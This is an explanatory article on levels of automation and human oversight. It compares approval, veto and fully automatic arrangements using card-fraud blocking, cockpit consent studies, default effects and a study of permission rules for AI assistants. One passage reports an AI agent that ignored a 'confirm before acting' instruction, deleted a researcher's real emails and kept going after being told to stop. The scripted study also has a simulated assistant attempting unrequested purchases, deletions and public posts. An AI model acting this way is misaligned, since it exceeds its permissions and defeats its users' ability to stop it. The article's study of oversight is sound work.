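# Human autonomy and levels of automation: how automatic decisions differ from recommendations that a human must approve

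## Levels of automation, from advice to automatic action

A level of automation is a position on a scale of how a person and a machine share a task. At the bottom, the person does everything, and at the top, the machine acts without asking or telling anyone. Engineers drew up the best-known scale in 1978 for the remote control of undersea vehicles. People have since adapted it for aviation, cars and, in the last few years, AI agents, which are AI systems with tools for actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money.

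A bank that screens card payments for fraud must choose how much to automate. Suppose someone uses a customer's card at two in the morning to buy $900 worth of electronics in a country where the customer has never shopped, and the bank's software rates the payment as probably fraudulent. The software could show the case to a fraud analyst and do nothing more, block the card once the analyst agrees, block it unless the analyst objects within a minute, or block it immediately and notify the analyst. All four arrangements can use the same software with the same error rate. A quick block saves money if a thief has the card, but if the customer is on holiday, it leaves them unable to pay at the till.

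Autonomy has two meanings here, which people often confuse. Machine autonomy is how far a system acts without human direction or consent. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to govern their own life by their own reasons. When the bank moves its software from advice to automatic blocking, machine autonomy increases and the analyst loses some say over individual cards. The effect on the cardholder's personal autonomy is less clear, since an analyst who approves a block may not have asked the cardholder either.

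Machine autonomy also has two parts. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to do a job without outside help, from self-directedness, which is freedom from outside control. Software that can detect a fraudulent payment and block the card unaided is self-sufficient. If the bank makes it wait for permission each time, it becomes less self-directed but remains just as self-sufficient. Approvals and vetoes restrict what software is allowed to do without reducing its abilities.

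### Four stages of a task

A machine may do nearly all of one part of a job and none of another, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Designers can set the level of automation for each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

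In the card case, the software first collects the amount, shop, place, time and the card's history. It then estimates how likely fraud is. Next, it selects a response: let the payment through, decline it, text the cardholder, or block the card. Finally, it sends an instruction that stops the card from working.

No analyst could read every payment at a large bank, so the first two stages will be close to fully automatic whatever the bank decides about the rest. The third and fourth stages, choosing a response and carrying it out, can still be automated to different degrees. An analyst may choose the response while software carries it out at every shop and cash machine within a second, which is low automation in choosing and high automation in acting. Alternatively, software may choose the response by a fixed rule, while a clerk has to enter each block by hand. Describing a fraud system as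 "automated" therefore doesn't specify which of these arrangements the bank uses.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the level of automation at each stage mainly by how it affects the performance of the people involved, and secondarily by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Experimenters have since measured how different levels affect human performance.

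### The ten levels

The scale is older than the four stages. It comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied vehicles with mechanical arms that an operator steers from a distance. A fully autonomous undersea robot was not yet feasible, and as Johnson and colleagues recount, the levels offered a way to get some of the benefits without one. The original table filled three pages, with one column for the human, one for the computer, and arrows between them showing who requests options, who selects, who approves, who starts the action and who reports on it.

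Later writers condensed this to ten lines. The table below gives the wording from 2000 and applies each level to the bank's card. "The human" is the analyst throughout.

| Level | Wording of 2000 | The suspicious card payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer offers no assistance; the human must take all decisions and actions | The analyst reads the payment records, suspects fraud and blocks the card |
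| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | The software lists every response open to the bank |
| 3 | The computer narrows the selection down to a few | The software offers two: text the cardholder or block the card |
| **4** | The computer suggests one alternative | The software suggests a block; nothing happens unless the analyst acts on it |
| **5** | The computer executes that suggestion if the human approves | The software blocks the card once the analyst clicks "approve" |
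| **6** | The computer allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | The software announces a block and places it after one minute unless the analyst stops it |
| **7** | The computer executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | The software blocks the card and sends the analyst a notice |
| 8 | The computer informs the human only if asked | The software blocks the card; the analyst finds out by looking it up |
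| 9 | The computer informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | The software blocks the card and reports only the cases it selects for reporting |
| 10 | The computer decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | The software blocks the card with no input from the analyst and no report |

The four levels in bold matter most for distinguishing advice from automatic action. At level 4, the software recommends an action, but the recommendation has no effect unless a person acts on it. At level 5, the system carries out the action only if a person approves it. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the analyst vetoes it. At level 7, the system notifies the analyst only after the block.

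If the analyst is at lunch, the card keeps working at levels 4 and 5, but at levels 6 and 7 the system blocks it. That is an automatic decision because the system both made it and put it into effect without a person's consent to that particular block.

The step from level 4 to level 5 is different in kind. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, a paper for the US Air Force, lists similar grades of authority and distinguishes "recommend" from "approval" mainly by who carries out the action. The machine does it after an approval, whereas after a recommendation the person decides who will. So the analyst has the same power to refuse at both levels, but has less to do to accept at level 5.

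Sources differ in how they number the levels. A US Federal Aviation Administration design standard, FAA's *Automation* (2003), lists the same ten steps from high to low without numbers. One summary of Parasuraman and colleagues that circulates online gives the number 5 to a system that acts unless the human intervenes, which is level 6 in the table. Cars have their own scale from 0 to 5, on which level 5 means the car can drive itself everywhere. A fraud system at level 5 in the table still needs a human's permission to block a card. From here on, a level number without a named scale refers to the table.

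### In, on and out of the loop

Many people describe the human's role by its relation to a loop instead of by numbered level. A human is in the loop when the system needs a person's consent before each action, as at level 5, or when the person acts directly, as at the lower levels. A human is on the loop when they monitor a system that acts by itself and can intervene, as at level 6. Humans are out of the loop when nobody is in a position to monitor the system or intervene, as at levels 8 to 10 unless someone checks what the system is doing. The analyst is a reviewer when in the loop, because they must approve or reject each block before it takes effect, and a supervisor when on the loop.

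At level 7, the analyst can be out of the loop or on the loop, depending on whether we consider a single block or the whole night's run. The software notifies the analyst only after it has blocked a card, so the analyst is out of the loop for that block. But the analyst can lift the block, and can switch the software off before it places the next hundred, so the analyst is on the loop for the run as a whole.

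How much control a human on the loop has depends on the time available to intervene. Miller's "override" grade lets the machine proceed, perhaps after an agreed delay, until the supervisor steps in, and Miller warns that nothing guarantees the supervisor can do so soon enough. A supervisor with one minute to veto each decision has real power when there is one card an hour, but at two hundred cards a minute the arrangement is close to level 7.

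Researchers who study how people work with automation also use "out of the loop" to describe a state of mind. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, describe drivers who are formally in the loop but out of it in practice, because long stretches of monitoring have left them with little grasp of what the car is doing. The loop terms defined above refer to the formal arrangement, which may give a person a power they are unable to use.

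### User roles for AI agents

The ten levels suit a single decision, such as whether to block one card, but an AI agent carries out a series of tasks. The bank might have an agent handle the whole case by investigating the payment, contacting the customer, blocking or clearing the card, and writing up the file. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for such systems, based on the role left to the user.

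As an operator, the analyst runs the investigation and uses the agent for help, such as summarising the card's history. The agent needs the analyst's approval before it takes any action it proposes. As a collaborator, the analyst shares the planning and the work with the agent. For example, the agent checks the shop while the analyst phones the customer, and the analyst can take over the agent's part at any time. As a consultant, the analyst gives views when prompted while the agent leads the work. The analyst can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

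The roles do not correspond neatly to the ten levels. Approval is in the middle of the older scale, but the approver is fourth of five in the newer one, one step short of full machine autonomy. The positions differ because the older scale covers "a single elemental decisive step", in the words of its original title, while a role covers a whole job. An operator's agent waits for consent at every step, so it never rises above level 5. An approver's agent is at level 5 for the few listed actions that need approval and at level 7 or higher for everything else.

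"A human approves its actions" is therefore true of both agents, but it means little without a list of the actions that need approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, uses the five roles and also records which actions need explicit approval, whether an approval covers one action or all later ones as well, and whether the user can withdraw it. An analyst who gives standing permission for card blocks, approving them all in advance, has moved the agent from level 5 to level 7 or beyond for every later block, although the product is the same and the analyst's role is still approver.

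Someone also has to decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues let the user specify these before work starts, but they leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. An agent that makes that judgment itself also determines how often anyone is asked for approval. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent, so the approver in a chain of agents need not be a person.

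Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and that autonomy does not simply rise with the agent's abilities. To show this, they hold the model, tools, computer and request fixed, and describe how the agent would behave at each of the five levels. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a less capable one that runs calculations in the background all day, unsupervised.

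Existing evaluations mostly miss this distinction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and a high score on one doesn't show whether the agent would have asked before acting. Feng and colleagues, who would also like outside bodies to certify agents by level, suggest a test that starts with no human help and adds help until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least help it needs determines its level. This test is better, but its result still depends partly on ability. A clumsy agent that never asks before acting would fail the early rounds and receive a low level, even though nothing in its design makes it wait.

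### Objections to a single scale

At level 3 the software narrows the options and the analyst chooses among them. Suppose the software goes through a million payments and passes thirty to the analyst. The analyst has full authority over those thirty and none over the rest, which nobody at the bank will ever look at. Johnson and colleagues doubt that fetching options should rank below choosing among them if whoever fetches the options can filter them and the chooser has no other way to learn what they were. They conclude that the levels are not a true order from less to more. They also describe a machine in the middle of the scale that can do all the work itself but runs only at a human's direction. Its level makes it semi-autonomous, but it is fully autonomous if the test is self-sufficiency and has no autonomy if the test is self-directedness.

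Their main complaint is that a level records who does what but leaves out how each side depends on the other. For example, two fraud systems could both be at level 5, even if one shows the analyst just a card number and an "approve" button, while the other also shows its reasons, its confidence and the responses it ranked lower, and lets the analyst limit what it may propose next time. Only the second gives the analyst much basis for judging a proposal. Even the original three-page table had a similar gap. At level 6, the human was supposed to be informed in time to stop the action, yet the table contained no "stop" function.

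A level also leaves out how much is being decided. Besides authority, Miller considers how broad a task the machine takes on and how many resources it controls. An assistant told to get you to Los Angeles by Monday has more autonomy than one told which flight to book on which website, and an assistant who can spend $5,000 without asking has more than one who must check anything over $100. At the bank, one click might approve a block on one card or on all 40,000 cards used at a shop that lost its customer data, and both are level 5. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the cars in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US contest for driverless vehicles, which were fully autonomous on the course but could not have gone out for groceries.

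Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that more automation does not have to mean less human control. He puts the two on separate axes instead of at opposite ends of a single scale. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because there is no time for anyone to step in. Piano playing has low automation and high human control, and a mousetrap is low on both. He wants designers to aim for high levels of both, as in a surgical robot that lets a surgeon make finer cuts in hard-to-reach organs. He blames excessive automation for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where pilots had no training in overriding a system that their manual did not describe. Too much human control can also be deadly, so the reverse thrusters on a jet engine will not engage until a sensor in the landing gear detects that the plane is on the ground.

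The scale's trade-off is still real for a single decision to block a card, because either somebody consented to the block or nobody did, and no interface design changes that. Shneiderman's second axis is useful for describing the system as a whole. A bank can let its software block cards at level 7 while analysts set the thresholds and study the mistakes, and cardholders can lift a wrong block from their phones in seconds. People then have considerable control over the blocking, though they exercise it before and after each block.

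The critics do not agree on a replacement. Johnson and colleagues want machines that work as better teammates. Shneiderman holds that computers are not teammates or collaborators and should support human activity. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human performance with automation, worry instead that models of levels and stages predict poorly what operators do in complex real systems. Wickens (2017) defends the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others can partly answer the criticism of its usefulness in design.

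Sheridan replies that the critics are attacking something he did not propose. The levels described the design options that he and Verplank could see for one step of a task. By 2000 he was remarking that people had taken them more seriously than expected. In 2018, according to Canellas and Haga, he wrote that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation", and he named the driving levels as a scale that does not fit its context. The engineering body behind the driving levels similarly says that its standard imposes no requirements.

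This is a fair defence of the 1978 report, but it does not cover later uses of the scale. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to sort their in-house agents by risk, traces its levels back to Sheridan and Verplank and ties stricter controls to higher levels. The FAA's 2003 standard went further, advising that automation should not go beyond suggesting a preferred option (level 4) for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk. A bank that adopted this rule could let software block any card whose owner had reported it stolen, but an analyst would have to decide what to do about the $900 electronics purchase.

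## Where a recommendation becomes an automatic decision

The bank can tell whether an analyst really decides about that $900 purchase by checking what happens if the analyst does nothing. Up to level 5, the card keeps working. Automatic decisions begin at level 6, where the software blocks the card.

Whether a system recommends or decides depends on what it can do without a person's approval, whatever its user has told it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a safety researcher told an AI agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. She had asked for level 5, but the agent was still able to delete messages without her approval.

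The test also needs care when the harmful outcome is a form of inaction. A bank's computer has to issue an instruction to block a card, but a job applicant can be turned down without one. If software ranks 300 applicants and a manager reads only the top ten files, the other 290 people lose their chance without anyone clicking anything. For decisions like this, the test should be what happens to the person affected when nobody acts.

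A system can pass this do-nothing test and still give people little say, so it is worth applying three more.

The timing test is whether a person approved the action before it took effect. Lifting an automatic block the next morning may repair some of the harm, but it doesn't mean anyone approved the block.

The authority test is whether the reviewer can change the outcome. An analyst has no authority if a manager reinstates every block they reject. Authority also varies in degree. Someone who can rewrite an agent's email has more authority than someone who can only stop the email. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that let reviewers do more than approve or reject. LangChain's software lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, and Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the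 details before anything runs.

The judgment test is whether the reviewer formed a view of the specific case. An analyst who approves everything to clear the queue fails this test, even when acting in time and with full authority. This is nominal approval, and it is hard to detect because the record looks the same whether or not the analyst considered the case.

The do-nothing and timing tests settle whether a decision is automatic. The authority and judgment tests settle how much a human approval is worth.

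### Six hard cases

| Arrangement | Does it wait for a person? | Does consent come first? | Can a person change the outcome? | Has a person judged this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second veto window | No | No | For five seconds | Rarely |
| One click approves 500 cases | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer can take cases out | Usually not |
| Shortlist: the candidates left off | No | No | Only by going back to the full list | No |
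| Temporary block, reviewed next day | No | No | Yes, from the next day | Yes, but afterwards |
| Consent given once to a class of actions | No | Yes, to the class | Yes, by withdrawing consent | No |
| Second AI system as approver | No | No | Only if the system refers the case to someone | No |

If an analyst stays silent during a five-second veto window, the bank can't tell whether they agreed or were reading another case. Silence would be better evidence of agreement if the window were an hour and the bank knew the analyst had opened the file, but the arrangement would still be a veto.

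The click that approves 500 cases is the only one of the six that passes both the do-nothing test and the timing test for every action it covers. Whether it passes the judgment test depends on the cases. Reading 500 unrelated payments at 30 seconds each would take more than four hours, so an analyst who approves the batch after ten minutes has spent about a second on each. But if all 500 cards were used at one shop that lost its customer data, every case depends on that one fact, which the analyst can judge properly in ten minutes.

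When software draws up a shortlist for human review, its choice is a recommendation for the people on the list and an automatic decision for everyone else, unless somebody considers them by another route. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, the protocol for a medical trial, describes an example. Each week an algorithm scores all the eligible patients of a primary care practice, and two specialists in palliative care, which aims to relieve the suffering of seriously ill people, review the 40 with the highest scores. The specialists check records where necessary and can reject a patient for 90 days. The patient ranked 41st gets no human review from this process, though presumably her own doctor can still refer her. A job applicant ranked 41st by hiring software may have no other route.

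The temporary card block shows why the timing test is necessary. Suppose the block lapses the next morning unless an analyst confirms it. Extending the block is then an approved decision, but the first night is an automatic one, because the customer has already spent it unable to pay for a hotel without anyone having agreed to the block. If the block instead continues until somebody lifts it, both the first night and the extension are automatic.

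The do-nothing test and the timing test also give opposite results, this time in the other direction, when a person gives standing permission for a class of actions. A customer who tells an agent to pay any household bill under $200 has consented before every payment. But if a wrong bill for $190 arrives, the agent pays it unless the customer steps in. The customer set the terms but never saw that bill, so the payment is an automatic decision.

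A second AI system that approves the first one's actions may well catch mistakes, particularly if the two fail in different ways. But the actions it approves still take effect without human consent, so a bank that records this step as "approval" should also record who or what approved them.

The phrase "human in the loop" obscures most of these differences. Strictly, it means that a person must consent before each action, and only the 500-case click meets that standard. But people use the phrase much more loosely. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a typical definition that requires only human input "at some level", which nearly all of the six could meet. They compare this loose use to greenwashing, because it makes a system sound safe without disclosing what the human does. They also see a legal incentive for it, since some European data protection rights apply only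 to decisions "based solely on automated processing".

The phrase "in the loop" is confusing partly because, in their account, it merges two kinds of loop. A colleague who keeps you in the loop sends you information and normally expects nothing back. In a control loop, such as the one that steers a remote-controlled robot, information comes in and instructions go back out. An analyst who receives a notice of every block is in the first kind of loop, so the bank can truthfully say the analyst is "in the loop" even though the analyst controls nothing.

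A single product can also combine several arrangements, so a buyer learns very little from one label for the whole product. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, OpenAI's Operator agent asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, needs a person's active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

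Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for decision systems and apply the do-nothing test instead, checking whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or acts only on a positive instruction. Their objection has less force against the strict definition, which specifies that the machine must wait, but that definition still leaves out what the reviewer can see, change or understand.

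### Consent and exception in the cockpit

Airline pilots have worked with approval and veto arrangements for decades. Wilson and colleagues find the approval arrangement, called management by consent, in a 1991 account by Charles Billings. The automation works toward goals the crew has set, but needs the crew's consent before it starts a new phase of flight or takes certain critical steps. The Airbus A320, for example, does not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it. Under management by exception, the automation does everything the flight requires unless a pilot objects. A flight management computer can follow a programmed route for hours this way, and the crew steps in only when something changes, such as when air traffic control gives a new instruction.

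The power to switch a machine off is a veto. Pilots of older airliners, for example, could switch off the yaw damper, a device that steadies an aircraft against swinging from side to side. One could argue that it ran with their consent, but that stretches "consent" to include a veto, because the damper kept running if they did nothing.

Air traffic controllers may face a similar change of role. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied proposals to give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and have controllers intervene only in exceptional cases.

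In *Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, in which automation acts only with the pilot's approval. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception, in which automation acts unless the pilot intervenes, when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them, which helps explain why they wanted to approve its actions.

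Being asked for consent protects pilots less than they might hope. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that called for the pilot to refuse consent or intervene. The experiment examined how the type of conflict, time pressure and display design affected the pilots' ability to make an informed decision.

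*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) divides the conflicts into two types. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong for the situation. It may break another flight restriction or be impossible to follow, like a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's present one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does too little, too much or something other than what the pilot expected.

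Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed actions go ahead. They were worst at detecting implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the approach's stored altitude restrictions. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but if it is only switching to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects the crew to follow those restrictions. A pilot who agrees to the runway change has unknowingly agreed to the deletion too.

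Olson and Sarter attributed the failures to poor feedback from the automation and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Pilots tend to check the instruments that will confirm what they expect, so they have no reason to look where an unexpected change would appear. In a simulator study that Olson describes, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

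Making consent easier also had a drawback, because pilots whose equipment automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer and autopilot were less likely to notice the impossible "descent". When the aircraft climbed instead, they were slow to respond, and some started looking for a fault in the autopilot. Detection did not improve steadily with experience, since pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to detect inappropriate behaviour by the system that handled digital clearances. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection. The second finding is more surprising, as one might expect a distrustful pilot to check more.

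These pilots had the authority to refuse, and the automation waited for their answer. They failed the judgment test not from laziness but because the automation did something different from what they thought they had approved. Since every descent in the experiment included a conflict, the results can't show how often this happens on ordinary flights, but they do show that trained professionals can give consent without knowing what they are consenting to. For an approval to count for much, the reviewer has to see the whole proposed action, including its side effects.

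### Why the default matters

A default is the outcome that follows unless someone acts to change it, and it matters most for the cases nobody reviews.

Suppose a fraud analyst reviews 60% of the card blocks that software proposes and agrees with 90% of those. If the analyst must approve each block, the bank blocks 54% of the cards (60% × 90%). If each block goes ahead unless the analyst vetoes it, the bank also blocks the 40% the analyst never reviewed, for a total of 94%. The software and the analyst's judgments are the same in both cases. In general, if the analyst reviews a share *a* of cases and agrees with a share *g* of those, the bank carries out *a* × *g* of the proposed blocks under approval and 1 − *a*(1 − *g*) under a veto. The difference is 1 − *a*, the share of cases that nobody reviewed.

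This simple model assumes that the analyst judges equally well either way. In practice, a default can also influence people's decisions on the cases they review, because disagreeing may mean extra clicks, a written reason or an awkward conversation.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, measured the effect of such a default in a randomised trial at a network of cancer clinics. An algorithm used health records to identify 562 patients with advanced cancer. In one arm, the system ordered a palliative care consultation by default, and clinicians could opt out but had to give a reason. In that arm, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. A smaller share received systemic cancer therapy, such as chemotherapy, near the end of life (6% compared with 16%).

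The trial does not isolate the effect of inertia, because clinicians in the default arm also had to give a reason for refusing. But a hospital that counts both approval and opt-out as "the clinician decides" would miss a difference of this size. The default probably helped many patients here by getting them a conversation that busy clinics tend to put off, though the same mechanism would push through a bad order just as easily.

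The default has much less influence when a prompt requires an answer. If an agent stops and shows two buttons, "allow" and "deny", the whole job stays stuck until someone answers, and either answer takes one click. The outcome then depends mainly on how people answer.

### Standing rules and the habit of choosing "ask"

Standing permission could reduce constant prompts by letting people set the rules in advance, when nobody is in a hurry. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting the inbox to travelling to the airport and finishing the trip plans. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the user's request. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the request: phoning the airport, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge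 pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

One group had to allow or deny every action. A second group had automated review, in which a language model had assessed each action beforehand, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions, such as adding the trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

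| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than those with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

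The rules participants wrote explain much of this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to the person each time an action comes up, so participants were prompted about 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked the other 31.

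The rules did not save many interruptions either. People in this group had about seven fewer prompts each than those who approved everything, but five of the seven were for actions outside the categories, which would have run without a prompt regardless of the rules. Their own choices removed only about two prompts each. The saving in total time was too small to be reliable.

People chose "ask" so often partly because the categories were broad. "Never spend money" would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the airport ride that the user had requested. Both of the actions that touched private information were overreach, so "never" would not have blocked anything the user wanted there, yet 23 of the 35 still chose "ask". They then approved 32 of the 46 requests they received. Their choice of "ask" is easier to understand than their approvals, because they could not have known in advance that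 every such request that day would be unnecessary.

It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more when asked. Part of the reason may be that those who wrote "never" rules received no prompts in that category, leaving a more permissive group to answer. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 31 of the 35 received the prompt about travel insurance and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, against 35% among people who were asked to approve every action. Perhaps people assumed that a request arriving under their own rules had already passed some kind of check, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

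Approving overreach isn't necessarily a mistake, since somebody who says yes to $12 insurance may want insurance. Yan accounts for this by separating what the task authorised from what participants had said beforehand that they preferred. In 56 cases, a participant received a prompt under an "ask" rule for a kind of action they had said the assistant should "never" take. Participants approved 24 of these prompts. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, and the study can't distinguish them from people who gave in.

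No real money or messages were at stake, and the whole study, including questionnaires, took participants about eleven minutes on average. The three designs also differed in several ways at once. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants. The experiment is therefore better evidence about these designs than about standing permission in general. It does suggest that people's sense of control is a poor guide to their actual control, because participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

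The automated reviewer did better than its group's result suggests. It referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. It allowed eight actions without asking anyone, all of which the task required, and nothing went wrong. In this small script, overreach therefore happened only when a person approved it.

Yan suggests that interfaces should show people what an "ask" rule will lead to, and turn repeated answers into narrower rules. For instance, if a user keeps approving messages to one person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. Another suggestion is a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. That would replace an approval with a veto, so every action the user fails to notice would go through. A countdown is reasonable for moving a promotional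 email to the trash, where the user can recover it, but not for publishing a post that friends may read before anyone takes it down.

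## Whose autonomy is affected

The people in Yan's experiment supervised an assistant that acted for them, so they bore the consequences of what they approved. In banking, hiring and welfare, those consequences usually fall on someone else. Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan to start a delivery business, the software recommends a refusal, and a loan officer agrees. If the software had refused her automatically, the officer would have lost a decision, but the applicant would have lost something only if the officer might have listened to her or noticed something the software missed.

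Automation can affect the autonomy of four parties. The professional is the person who would otherwise have decided, such as a loan officer. The delegator hands one of their own tasks to a system, as a customer does when she lets an automated assistant manage her savings. The person affected is the one the decision is about, who may also be the delegator, like the customer with the savings assistant, or may have delegated nothing, like a loan applicant. The public governs itself by setting the rules under which banks, courts and welfare offices decide.

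| Level | Loan officer | Customer with a savings assistant | Loan applicant | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: the system suggests | Decides, perhaps under pressure to agree | Makes every choice and does the work | Gets an officer's decision, which may or may not reflect her case | Can question a named official about each decision |
| 5: the system acts on approval | Keeps the power to refuse | Makes every choice and does less work | Same as level 4 | Same as level 4, if officers really consider the cases |
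| 6: the system acts unless vetoed | Has a say only until the time runs out | Can stop a transfer if she notices it in time | Gets the software's answer unless an officer steps in | Depends more on the rules and on how long officers have |
| 7: the system acts, then informs | Has no say beforehand, but may help set the rules | Gives up single choices and can still end the arrangement | Gets a faster answer that nobody has considered | Controls decisions through rules, audits and appeals |

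The loan officer's discretion decreases down the column, but the applicant's position is the same at levels 4 and 5. Requiring approval protects the officer's discretion, which helps the applicant only if the officer uses it to consider her case. A prejudiced officer could use it against her.

Even a recommendation can affect the autonomy of both the person making a decision and the person it is about. Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* gives the example of risk scores in criminal courts. Judges may feel pressure to conform to the scores, which limits their freedom to decide. Defendants are judged on how other people with similar profiles behaved, instead of strictly on their own actions and circumstances.

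### What personal autonomy requires

A person can lose a task without losing autonomy, and philosophers disagree about what losing autonomy involves. Some focus on a person's motives. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it acts against his own will when he takes it. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), similarly held that autonomous people can reflect on their motives and either accept them or try to change them, provided that nobody has manipulated that reflection.

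On this account, an automatic decision is compatible with a person's autonomy if it carries out a wish they endorse. A system that gives them a motive they would reject on reflection undermines their autonomy, even if it only makes suggestions. But the account barely applies to the loan applicant, because the refusal stops her from getting what she wants without changing what she wants.

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) covers her case better. Raz held that an autonomous life needs independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit who can choose when to eat and sleep but nothing of importance. By this standard, a refusal that ends the applicant's plan for a business is worse than one that denies her a second credit card. She loses the same option whether an officer or a program refuses her. Automation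 may still matter if twenty banks use the same software, because one mistake in it could shut her out of all of them. Twenty officers who judged for themselves would probably not all make that mistake, but twenty who followed the software's recommendation would.

Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar helped to develop, hold that people acquire and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. Some versions also require others to recognise a person as having authority over her own life. On those versions, how the bank treats the applicant matters even when the outcome and her options are the same. If nobody will answer her questions, the bank has failed to recognise that authority, whether an officer or a program made the decision.

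### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

Giving up decisions can be an autonomous act. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI systems?*, imagines that Sarah, who is busy, asks her friend John to buy her groceries and choose whatever he wants. Sarah has hardly lost her autonomy, because she asked him freely and does not have to eat what he buys. Prunkl argues that the same is true when people delegate tasks to AI, provided they do so voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to, so more machine autonomy does not inherently mean less human autonomy.

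Automatic saving is a similar case. A customer tells her bank to move $200 into savings every payday because she knows she would spend the money if the bank asked her each time. Each transfer is an automatic decision under a standing permission. Requests for approval would give her more control over each transfer but make it harder for her to live as she wants.

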